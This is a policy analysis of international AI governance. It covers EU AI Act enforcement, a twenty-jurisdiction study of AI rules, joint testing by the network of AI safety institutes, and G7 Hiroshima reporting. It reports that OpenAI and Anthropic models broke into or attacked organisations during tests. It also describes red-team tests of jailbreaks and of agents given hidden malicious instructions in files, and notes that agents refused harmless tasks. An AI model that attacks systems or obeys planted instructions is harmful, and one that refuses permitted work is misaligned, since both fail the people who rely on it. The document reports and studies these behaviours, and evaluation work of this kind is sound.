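Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, including OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Meta refused, claiming that the Code restricts innovation. The Commission's current list has 21 names. Besides Mistral, Cohere and Aleph Alpha, it includes smaller European developers such as Pleias in France and Domyn in Italy. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The main Korean, Emirati and Chinese developers, including Naver, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute, DeepSeek and Moonshot, are not on the list.

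The number of signatures is a poor measure of safety. An earlier European Commission list had 28 names, including several small firms that are no longer listed, and most of the companies on either list will probably never train a model with systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models* that Aleph Alpha planned to endorse only the transparency and copyright chapters because it had moved away from frontier models. In *A Signature and a Stance*, the company said it had helped shape the Code and valued transparency as a way to build trust with customers and partners. That is a good reason for a business supplier to sign, but it has little to do with risks such as biological weapons.

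The Commission's list does not show which companies have the heavier duties. Mistral has very probably trained at least one model above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, uses all of its 123 billion parameters for every token, so training it on about 13.6 trillion tokens would have reached the threshold. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models, released the same month, on about 15 trillion. Cohere's Command A, with 111 billion parameters, would also need about 15 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, which is too close for outsiders to tell whether it did. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

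The experts who drafted the safety chapter think the 10^25 FLOP threshold will soon include too many developers. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with the text, they say they wrote the chapter for about five to fifteen companies. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the threshold within a few years. They want the Commission to raise it, make the presumption quicker to contest, or consider thresholds based on capability.

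Raising the figure would exempt some followers regardless of what their models can do. The best argument for the drafters' proposal is that the AI Office has few staff and should spend its time on the models most likely to do harm. Letting developers quickly contest the presumption with test results would also help the office focus on those models, without exempting a follower merely for being behind.

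### What enforcement has produced since August 2026

The AI Office can now demand documents, test a model itself, restrict its sale in Europe and fine its developer. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to any company with turnover below €500 million, so a developer with turnover of €150 million could lose a tenth of it, a much larger share than OpenAI or Google would face.

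So far the Office has mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. In one, some developers of the most advanced models had to explain their security, their use of outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. In the other, the Office questioned more than thirty companies about copyright and training data because they had neither published the required summary nor joined informal talks with the Office.

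The Commission has not named the recipients, though Arab 48 reported that they included Chinese companies. Developers behind the frontier were probably more common in the copyright group. If so, the Commission has so far dealt with most of them over paperwork and has raised dangerous abilities only with the leading developers.

OpenAI disclosed in July that during a test its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then reported that Claude had attacked three organisations during its own tests. On 6 November the Office asked both companies how many such incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists that the companies had filed reports. The Commission still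 lacked an overall picture, however, and had learned of some cases from the press.

Virkkunen also said that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A duty to report incidents works only as well as the developer's monitoring, and OpenAI and Anthropic have far more people for that than Mistral or Cohere. Mistral also cannot monitor the models its users download and run themselves.

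Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that the Commission may open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The legal case is complicated because the cyberattacks happened during research, which the Act partly exempts, but the sources thought they could count as failures of risk assessment.

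Politics could also slow the Commission down, since President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups have urged European leaders to support full enforcement. Until the Commission imposes a penalty or restricts a model, other governments can't tell whether the Act changes what companies do or mainly what they submit to the Commission.

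### Whether companies carry the rules abroad

The EU's rules could matter in other countries even if no government there copied them. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford explains that companies follow strict EU rules worldwide when the European market is too valuable to leave and a separate product for Europe would cost more than one strict version for everyone. The dispute over the AI Act is largely about whether a separate European version would cost more.

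Christoph (2026), as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, argues that AI developers can easily follow different rules in different markets. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, forced companies to rebuild how they stored and processed data, which left them little reason to keep a weaker system elsewhere. An AI developer, by contrast, can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the full risk assessments and disclosures. Preparing two sets of documents costs little compared with training a model. Christoph makes an exception for frontier general-purpose models, because reducing their risks may eventually require changes to the model itself.

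Iradukunda (2025), also cited by Schwab and colleagues, argues that the Code's safety measures already apply to the model itself and that customising the model for each market would be expensive. If so, companies that sign the Code will follow it everywhere.

Both are right about different parts of the Code. A company that trains its model to refuse to help make a nerve agent will probably sell that version in Canada too. Security is even harder to vary by country, because a thief who copies the weights from a data centre in Virginia gets the same model that Europeans use. But a company can turn the filters on its servers on or off by country, and it can send its model report to the EU without sending it to the Canadian government. Canadians may therefore get a safer model without their government learning how the developer tested it.

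The argument for one worldwide version is strongest for open-weight models. Mistral publishes one set of weights for everybody, so any change it makes to comply with European law also reaches users outside Europe, although they can undo it. A developer that dislikes the rules can keep a model out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with versions of Llama that could process images, citing unpredictable regulation.

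How much credit the EU deserves is also unclear. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had safety frameworks before the Code existed, and would probably have tested their models for biological risk without it. Some governments nonetheless seem to rely on EU rules. Schwab and colleagues found almost no Swiss rules on general-purpose AI, which expert reviewers attributed to Switzerland's reliance on the reach of the EU Act.

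### What twenty jurisdictions have written into law

Other governments could also copy the EU's rules into their own law. To find out how many had, Schwab and colleagues searched official texts in nineteen countries and the EU between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They included a law, guideline, strategy or bill if it defined general-purpose AI or a subtype such as generative AI, or dealt with a risk specific to such models. They left out defence, national security and companies' voluntary commitments.

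The researchers then broke these texts into individual provisions and recorded who had to do what and with what legal force. They sorted the provisions into four areas: assessing systemic risk; evaluating models and checking claims about them; prohibiting certain uses or abilities and detecting breaches; and reporting serious incidents. Where a full search found nothing, they recorded the absence to distinguish countries without a rule from those nobody had checked.

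One paper found 382 provisions in 101 texts. Sixteen jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of four areas according to its abstract, or fifteen according to its conclusion, which leaves out subnational governments. Only 85 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil have more than half of those. Eleven jurisdictions have provisions in all four areas, including France and Germany, which depend on EU law for part of their coverage. Only the EU, the UK, Australia, Japan and Brazil have more than one provision in each area.

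The pattern is similar in all four areas: governments recognise a problem but seldom require the developer to do anything about it.

| Area | What governments have written | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 46% of provisions give the job to a public authority | Fewer than a quarter require anyone to share the result with a named authority |
| Evaluation | 136 provisions, of which 90 allow or require self-assessment | Only six are in binding law, and most do not define a pass |
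| Prohibitions | 127 provisions, 90 of them aimed at particular uses | One concerns weapons of mass destruction and none concerns offensive hacking |
| Incident reporting | 27 provisions | Only three state both a deadline and a penalty |

The gap in prohibitions may be smaller than it looks, because some countries probably cover weapons and hacking in national security laws, which the study excluded. The gap in incident reporting is more worrying. Of the twenty jurisdictions studied, only the EU currently legally requires developers of general-purpose models to report serious incidents. California's Senate Bill 53, which the study did not cover, also requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. If someone used a Cohere model to attack a Canadian hospital, Canadian AI rules would not require Cohere to tell anyone.

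South Korea's rules come closest to the EU's. Its AI Framework Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and manage their risks. A model qualifies only if it took at least 10^26 FLOP to train, is state of the art and meets a test of how severe its effects could be. The developer of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore have systemic-risk duties in the EU but not the equivalent duties in South Korea. Naver's and Upstage's models probably fall below the Korean threshold too, so the strictest duties would apply mainly to foreign developers. The largest fine under the Act is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, which is negligible for a company of OpenAI's size.

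Schwab and colleagues report in their abstract that no binding duty outside the EU requires a developer to evaluate its model, but in their detailed results they count Article 30 of the South Korean act as one. Under that article, companies should make an effort to obtain certification for high-impact AI, so the abstract is probably more accurate.

The number of binding provisions is a poor measure of how much control a government has over models. Brazil has 18, second only to the EU, but none binds a company such as OpenAI or Mistral as a model developer. They come from criminal, judicial and electoral rules. One resolution requires courts to audit their own AI systems and report problems within 72 hours, and another covers people who distribute synthetic campaign material. A general AI bill that would impose duties on developers has been before the legislature for more than three years.

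Kenya has provisions in all four areas, but none are binding law. Its AI bill of February 2026 would create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers, let a regulator accredit auditors and require developers to assess risks. Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have similarly ambitious bills. The government's version of Chile's bill closely follows the EU Act, but Chilean experts told the researchers that the bill was unlikely to pass in its present form, partly because the administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it.

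The home countries of the other main followers have even less to offer a coalition. Canada relies on a voluntary code that most leading developers have not signed. The United Arab Emirates has many principles and guidelines, but its only binding provisions come from data protection rules in a Dubai financial zone. Many governments have copied the EU's category of high-risk uses, such as AI in medicine or hiring. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU has adopted by name the EU's category of general-purpose models with systemic risk.

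Even without binding law, companies cannot always ignore a government. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies treat ministry guidance as an order, and Japan's rules for buying generative AI require suppliers to pass tests. In the Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks its licence. The study could not measure such pressure systematically because it recorded what the texts require, not what companies do.

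The study has other limits. It is a working paper, and the researchers did not choose the twenty jurisdictions at random. They based their categories partly on the EU Act, which helps the EU come out best. A language model proposed the coding for about four-fifths of the records, though a researcher checked every one against the original text. The data also end three days before EU enforcement began. These limits probably do not overturn the finding that most provisions are voluntary, but they make the exact counts less reliable.

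### How governments could use the rules they have

Schwab and colleagues think governments can close many of the gaps before they agree on which AI abilities to prohibit. They suggest adding missing parts to existing laws, such as a way to detect breaches of a prohibition or an accredited body to carry out a required evaluation. Dubai's financial zone did this in 2026, when it created a certification system for data protection rules it had adopted in 2023. Governments can also ask for test results when they buy AI. This need not favour domestic companies, because a government can ask Mistral and OpenAI for the same evidence.

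A country without enforcement powers could also rely on the EU's. Schwab and colleagues follow Iradukunda in proposing that a government keep its own database of serious incidents, sorted into the Code's categories, and share it with the AI Office. If Kenya and Canada both reported that the same model had helped criminals attack hospitals, the Office could question the developer, test the model and restrict its sale in Europe. Sharing reports would also help address Virkkunen's complaint that nobody has an overall picture. Schwab and colleagues found no body in any of the jurisdictions whose job is to combine reports about different developers' models.

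The drawback is that Brussels would decide which cases to pursue and which methods to use. The Office would also need more people. The drafters of the safety chapter recommended 100 staff for its AI safety unit and 200 for implementing the Act as a whole. It already buys some outside expertise, including from METR, which is under contract to help it assess loss-of-control risks. Canada or Kenya would depend on a foreign regulator with limited time, but building a comparable one would cost them far more.

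Eleven jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's can act on its findings. If Canada's institute tested a Cohere model and found it dangerous, the institute could advise the company to withhold the model but could not require it to.

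## Joint testing by the network of AI safety institutes

AI safety institutes are government bodies that can agree with each other on how to test models, even if, like Canada's, they have no powers over companies. Since 2024 they have had an organisation for doing this.

Ten of these bodies founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. They came from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. Schwab and colleagues' sample of middle powers includes every member except the United States. China is not a member of the network.

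The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) set out four kinds of work for members: researching the risks of advanced AI, working towards common ways of testing models, developing shared approaches to interpreting the results, and helping countries at all levels of development take part. It qualified each promise with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" and did not oblige members to test anything.

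### What the new names changed

The British institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note on the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. The government said the institute would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in mid-2025. It remains the federal body responsible for evaluating frontier models, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026). But the Commerce Department also told it to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation, which is awkward for a member of a network that aims to establish common practices.

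In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of measuring AI, which would build public trust and so help people adopt the technology. Britain also became the network's coordinator, which lets it shape the work but not direct other members. The United States had been the first chair.

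These changes narrowed the network's remit. In 2024 its members planned to work on how to interpret test results, but the network's first guidance document, finished in July 2026, does not cover interpretation. Two institutes that get the same score on the same test can therefore still disagree about whether the model is too dangerous to release, and the network no longer seems to be trying to settle such disagreements.

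However, the narrower remit may have kept the United States in the network. The United States, its largest member, would probably have left if the network had set limits on what American companies could release. American officials attended the network's July 2025 meeting, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. In 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses CAISI, announced the network's list of agreed practices on its website.

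### What the institutes tested together

The network has published three joint exercises. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found none after July 2025.

The United States, Britain and Singapore led a joint testing pilot just before the founding meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the pilot as a proof of concept. Their safety institutes tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in several languages. The languages included Swahili and Yoruba, although Adan and colleagues found no documented African role in that analysis.

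The second exercise, which the network first reported at the Paris summit in February 2025, tested whether models that behave safely in English also do so in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. Singapore ran Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages: English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules).

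One of the two models thus came from a developer behind the frontier. But Vij and colleagues anonymised the results, so Mistral's customers cannot tell which scores belong to its model. They also give the size of both models as 20 to 30 billion parameters, far below Mistral Large 2's 123 billion, so it is unclear which Mistral model Singapore tested.

A third language model judged whether each response was acceptable. Human annotators from the member institutes then did the same, and their verdict counted where the two disagreed. On average, the annotators found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were mostly a little worse than in English and stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English figures. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of the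 jailbreaking prompts acceptably. On privacy, the models unexpectedly did worse in English than in several other languages.

The automated judge was less reliable than these averages suggest. It disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. It often accepted a response that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man at a given address. The model explained what the test would need and suggested getting legal advice. The judge accepted this because of the warning, while the human annotator thought the detail encouraged the user to go ahead. If Singapore had relied on the judge alone, the judge's errors in Japanese could have been larger than the gap with English that Singapore wanted to measure.

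Some prompts also didn't work in every country. Canada's institute marked the Cantonese responses by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016. The right answer to the same prompt therefore differed between members, and a common standard would have to allow for this.

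The third exercise, held in July 2025 without the United States, tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands. Singapore led the first, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in English and eight other languages, including Hindi for the first time. Two agents, one running on a large closed model and the other on a smaller open one, each attempted 156 tasks per language. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but required the agent to read a file containing a hidden malicious instruction, or were vague enough that a careless agent might send private data to the wrong person. The tools were simulated, so nothing the agents did affected real accounts.

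The closed model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the open one about 23%. Some failures involved no harm, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not use the tools properly. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. The two automated judges disagreed with people more often than in the second exercise, on 15% to 41% of tasks depending on the judge and the language. They were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Both were usually more lenient than people, but stricter in Mandarin.

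Britain led the other strand, on hacking. The British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open-weight models on puzzles that required finding hidden text by exploiting a weakness in a computer system. The puzzles came from two existing collections, Cybench and the easier Intercode. The institutes then changed one setting at a time to measure its effect on the results.

Most settings made little difference. Rewording the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools had no significant effect, and doubling the amount of text a model could process barely helped. The choice of puzzles mattered most, so two institutes that used different collections could reach very different conclusions about the same model even if they carefully matched everything else. Results also varied between attempts, and one model solved 57% of the Intercode tasks on some attempts but failed the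 same tasks on others. The uncertainty levelled off after about five attempts, a number that a testing standard could adopt. The finding about longer runs is less safe to adopt, because newer models can work productively for much longer.

### How far the results agreed

The exercises provide little evidence on whether two institutes running the same test get the same answer. In the language tests, Singapore ran the models and the other members mostly handled translation and marking. Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan the Japanese ones, to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results. Singapore also repeated the English tests three times and the Japanese ones twice, and judged the runs consistent enough to use only one run.

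Vij and colleagues found that over 80% of the differences in marks between English and other languages came from real differences in the models' responses, and the rest came from the people marking them. Agents were harder to mark. Annotators disagreed about whether sending personal data to a doctor without anonymising it was harmful, and some were more willing than others to call a task impossible to assess. Translation also caused errors. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, the tool could fail and make the agent look incompetent.

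Individual members also tried variations. South Korea varied the randomness of the closed model's choices and found no significant effect on safety. It also found that larger models usually passed more tasks than smaller ones, with one exception in the fraud tests that it couldn't explain. France rewrote the judge's instructions after noticing that they required the judge to identify the type of task it was marking, which the institutes already knew. These findings are modest, but they help later evaluators avoid the same mistakes, and an institute can make them without access to a frontier model.

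### From a shared test to a formal standard

To turn a testing method into a standard, the institutes first need a protocol that others can repeat, and the network then has to decide which parts of it to recommend generally. Singapore put the data and scoring methods from the second exercise on Moonshot, its free testing toolkit, so evaluators outside the network can use them. The network published a list of agreed practices and open questions in February 2026 and completed its first full guidance at a meeting in Seoul in July, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

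*Best Practice* (2026), the guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that evaluators decide why they are testing and define exactly what they want to measure. They should pick questions of suitable difficulty and check whether these might have been in the model's training data. They should score every model the same way, but may adjust the instructions to get each model's best performance, as long as they record the changes. They should also compare automated scores with human judgements on a sample of responses, a step that problems in the second and third exercises had shown to be necessary.

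The document covers only existing automated tests, mostly tests of ability. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and trials that measure how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. The EU's Code of Practice and the better company frameworks depend heavily on the kinds of tests it omits, so the guidance is still far from being a standard for judging a release. The network plans to cover agents next.

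The guidance also builds on an American document, NIST AI 800-2. Borrowing good statistical advice is reasonable, but NIST says its AI consortium will also promote the use of American AI, so middle powers may not want NIST to provide the starting point for every later standard.

Formal standards come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which have a joint subcommittee on AI. Its members are national delegations, each with one vote. They propose a standard, draft it and work towards consensus, usually with industry in the lead. Standards are voluntary unless a government refers to them in law. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, a 2024 policy paper, points out that this process is slow for a fast-changing field, that revisions typically come every five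 years, and that most finished standards are behind a paywall. NIST hopes to save time by writing "zero drafts", nearly complete texts that it submits to standards bodies.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposes three ways for institutes to take part in standard-setting. It rates each by how quickly the group involved could respond to new developments, how widely others would accept its decisions, and how much technical expertise it would have.

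| Who would set the standards | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | A suitable subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The EU and the ten countries that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration, including the United States | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
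| The broad membership of the ISO/IEC subcommittee, including Brazil, Egypt and India | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for understanding how models work inside |

The paper recommends using all three, with the institutes keeping them consistent. The existing network is closest to the Seoul group, though it includes Kenya and not Germany or Italy. It produced guidance fairly quickly, twenty months after its founding, but has not addressed safety thresholds, the subject best suited to such a group according to the paper. The paper assumed that the Seoul signatories had similar values and appetites for risk. That was reasonable in 2024 but is a poor assumption now that the US and the EU disagree about whether to regulate AI at all.

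For middle powers, an arrangement between the United States and China is the least attractive option, because those two countries could proceed without them. The ISO/IEC route gives Kenya or Canada the same formal vote as the United States, although large companies can afford to send more experts to write the drafts. The network's members could first try a method among themselves, since a small group can fix mistakes quickly, and then have their national standards bodies propose it to ISO/IEC. The EU could make the result matter sooner by accepting it as evidence under the AI Act.

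### Who can test a model before release

The joint exercises mostly avoided the problem of access because they relied heavily on open-weight models, which developers cannot withhold. The leading American models are closed, so an institute that wants to examine one before release needs the developer's agreement.

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda giving the American institute access to their models before and after release, but these were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Britain's institute had already tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June. Its access has since become unusually deep. In July 2026 it was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in configurations that neither company sold, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags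 ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Such access is valuable because filters on a commercial version can hide the underlying model's capabilities.

Britain's position is partly due to money. Its institute is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the leading models, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. It can give a developer useful findings in return for access. A small institute has less to offer, and each extra tester takes the developer's time and adds a risk of leaks.

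Even Britain's access proved fragile. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities considered them secure. Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The administration reversed the policy in October after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. When Bloomberg asked him how long the arrangement would last, he said that countries relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

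The British institute has no legal remedy when a developer refuses it early access to a model. It can test the model after its public release, as any customer could, but by then it is too late to delay the launch. The EU's AI Office could use its legal powers against such a developer, though developers don't need its approval to release a model.

It would make sense for Britain's institute to warn the EU's AI Office when it finds something dangerous, but developers probably share unreleased models with the institute partly because it cannot punish them. If its findings regularly led to EU fines, OpenAI and Anthropic might give it less access. Sharing testing methods is much easier than sharing results, which may be one reason the network has concentrated on methods.

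### What smaller members give and get

Adan and colleagues used published documents to work out what each of the ten members did in the three exercises. The institutes in charge of each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia ran its own tests in the second and third exercises. France, South Korea and the AI Office ran tests or variations in the third. The researchers found no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of the exercises.

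Kenya's role grew over the exercises. In the second, its staff marked and analysed the responses in Kiswahili. In the third, they also wrote ten new tasks about fraud, such as phishing and impersonation, and the tools for them. Without Kenya, the exercise would have relied entirely on public datasets and tasks from richer countries. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks and scored them using its own framework, so the documents do not show whether Kenya's institute could repeat the test alone.

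Canada's position was similar despite its wealth. It translated and analysed Cantonese and Farsi, and helped to analyse the hacking results. The documents do not show whether Canada and Kenya wanted to run models but could not, or were happy to leave that to others. Dividing the work is sensible, since ten institutes do not all need to run the same test, but it becomes a weakness if Singapore or Britain leaves, or if a member wants to investigate a danger the leaders do not consider important.

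A country can run a model without a large institute. Australia took part before it had announced an institute, by drawing on researchers at Data61, part of its national science agency (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). Adan and colleagues describe a Ugandan speech-recognition project in which one study needed only about 20 hours of processor time. Tests of large models need far more. But Kenya's institute already has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, so a modest, lasting supply of computing power would help it substantially.

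In return for their work, smaller members get credit as co-authors, experience, findings about their own languages and some influence over the next exercise. Much of the rest is available to outsiders, because the network publishes its reports and some of its data. India is not a member, but its officials can read the results for Hindi and Telugu without doing any of the work. This openness makes AI safer in more places, but it leaves few benefits reserved for members that would persuade a reluctant government to join or stay.

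Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models, lead at least one part of an exercise and be free to publish. No small institute can secure these terms for OpenAI's unreleased models, but the members could arrange them for models from Mistral, Cohere and Naver, whose home governments all belong to the network. Those companies would benefit more from one evaluation that ten governments had agreed to recognise than from ten separate evaluations.

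## Singapore, Japan and the International AI Safety Report as go-betweens

China is not a member of the network of safety institutes, so the network's meetings cannot settle anything between Chinese and American developers. Others have tried to bring rival sides together. In 2023 Japan found wording on AI that both Europe and the United States could accept. Singapore gathered American and Chinese scientists in 2025. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has advisers nominated by dozens of governments.

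### What a bridging actor does

A bridging actor hosts meetings, writes first drafts and supplies experts whom neither side sees as the other's agents. It also keeps rivals in one process when their governments are barely talking. It cannot compel anyone, and it cannot afford to keep a system going by paying for it, as Kindleberger's leader does. Coalition building, which Norway and Finland tried in 2026, differs because a coalition builder looks for countries that already tend to agree with it.

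Drafting probably gives a go-between the most power. People at a meeting usually amend the text in front of them rather than write a new one, so the drafter largely decides which questions they discuss. But a text that everyone has to accept tends to leave out what they disagree about most, such as when a model is too dangerous to release.

*Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026), a commentary from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, argues that influence over AI governance comes from convening as well as from technology, because hosts shape the agenda and each joint statement becomes a precedent. Its main example is ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, which works with the United States on standards, with China on its governance initiative and with India on infrastructure and skills, without adopting any of their models. It also cites the AI Principles of the OECD,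 an organisation of mostly rich democracies, which were voluntary in 2019 and have since become a baseline for the G20 and for national strategies.

This claim is broader than the research behind it. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) studied 327 documents that ASEAN, the African Union, the G20 and APEC (a forum of Pacific economies) issued between 2015 and 2024. The researchers used a language model to help code the documents and checked the quotations by hand. They found that all four forums gave priority to the same ten themes, including the digital economy, education, gender equality and climate policy. None of the ten is specifically about dangerous AI capabilities. The documents also record stated priorities, which forums can share without anyone acting differently.

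Convening could have any of three distinct results: people start to use the same terms, developers change what they do, or governments make binding rules.

### Japan and the Hiroshima Process

Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act and the American government was collecting voluntary promises from companies. Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process at the G7 summit in May, and by the end of October the members had agreed on a code of conduct that suited both approaches.

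The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* contains eleven voluntary actions. Under the code, developers should test their systems before release, both internally and with outside experts, for risks such as help with weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. They should also protect model weights, share information about incidents, label AI-generated content and publish reports on significant new models. Each jurisdiction may carry out these actions in its own way, so the EU could follow the code by putting similar duties into law and the United States could follow it by leaving them to companies.

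The code has no thresholds or penalties, but the G7 promised to develop ways of monitoring it. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the members asked the OECD to design a way to do this, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The result was a questionnaire, which opened to companies in February 2025.

#### What a report contains

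The first version of the questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has seven sections, covering finding risks, managing them, transparency, internal governance, labelling AI content, safety research and the wider benefits of AI. Companies explain, for example, how they test whether a system is fit to leave development, whether outsiders help to assess risks, and how they limit access to unreleased weights. Nearly all the answers are free text. Companies don't have to name a level of danger at which they would stop, and they can describe their testing without giving any results.

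The reports vary accordingly. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists a 10-page report from the Japanese firm ABEJA, an 18-page report from Hitachi and a 23-page report from Amazon. AI21, an Israeli developer behind the frontier, answers the opening question about types of risk in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) with a set of company tenets that match the OECD's principles.

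The OECD publishes every report in full without checking any of them. Companies that file a report can be recognised under a "HAIP Brand", but the OECD warns that it is neither endorsing their practices nor certifying that they follow the code. The brand is therefore a weak version of the safety label that would help Mistral or Cohere win customers.

#### Who has filed

On 30 November 2026, the OECD's register held 60 reports from about 44 organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft filed in both 2025 and 2026. Only three of the roughly 44 organisations are specialist developers of general-purpose models behind the frontier: Cohere, which filed in October 2026, and AI21 and Japan's Preferred Networks, which filed in 2025. Including large Japanese companies that train their own language models alongside their other businesses, such as NTT, NEC, SoftBank and Rakuten, would bring the total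 to at least seven, or about one in six.

Many of the other organisations that have filed mainly use AI or advise others on it. They include the company that runs the Paris metro and a South Korean preparatory school, which has filed twice. Naver, G42 and the Chinese laboratories have not filed. The G7's process never did much to connect with China, and an organisation can file only if its home jurisdiction meets one of the conditions in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

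In May 2026 the OECD launched a second version in Paris, with separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications or only use them (OECD, 2026). More than fifty organisations promised to complete it, including Mistral, Cohere and H Company, a French developer of AI agents. The OECD encouraged them to file by 1 September, but fewer than half had filed by the end of November. H Company had not, and neither had Mistral, which had also missed the Seoul deadline.

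The register contains some evidence that a host can persuade its own companies to take part. No French organisation filed in 2025, but ten did in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency. Japan, which started the process, has eleven filers, more than any other country. However, France has not yet persuaded the French company that matters most for safety.

#### What the reports changed

The Hiroshima Process has given companies a shared vocabulary, because organisations in a dozen countries have answered the same questions about testing, incidents and security.

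There is less evidence that G7 reporting changed companies' practices. According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, several of the first twenty filers found that writing a report clarified who was responsible for what and got technical, legal and executive staff talking to each other. These are the companies' own accounts, and they don't show that any company tested a model more thoroughly or delayed a release. Brookings found that the format made reports hard to compare and recommended stronger checks on what companies write.

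The companies strongly opposed any ranking of the reports, arguing that it would penalise honesty and discourage others from taking part. A company that admits a weakness in a voluntary report would indeed look worse than one that keeps quiet. But if customers cannot compare reports, a careful developer gains little from filing a good one.

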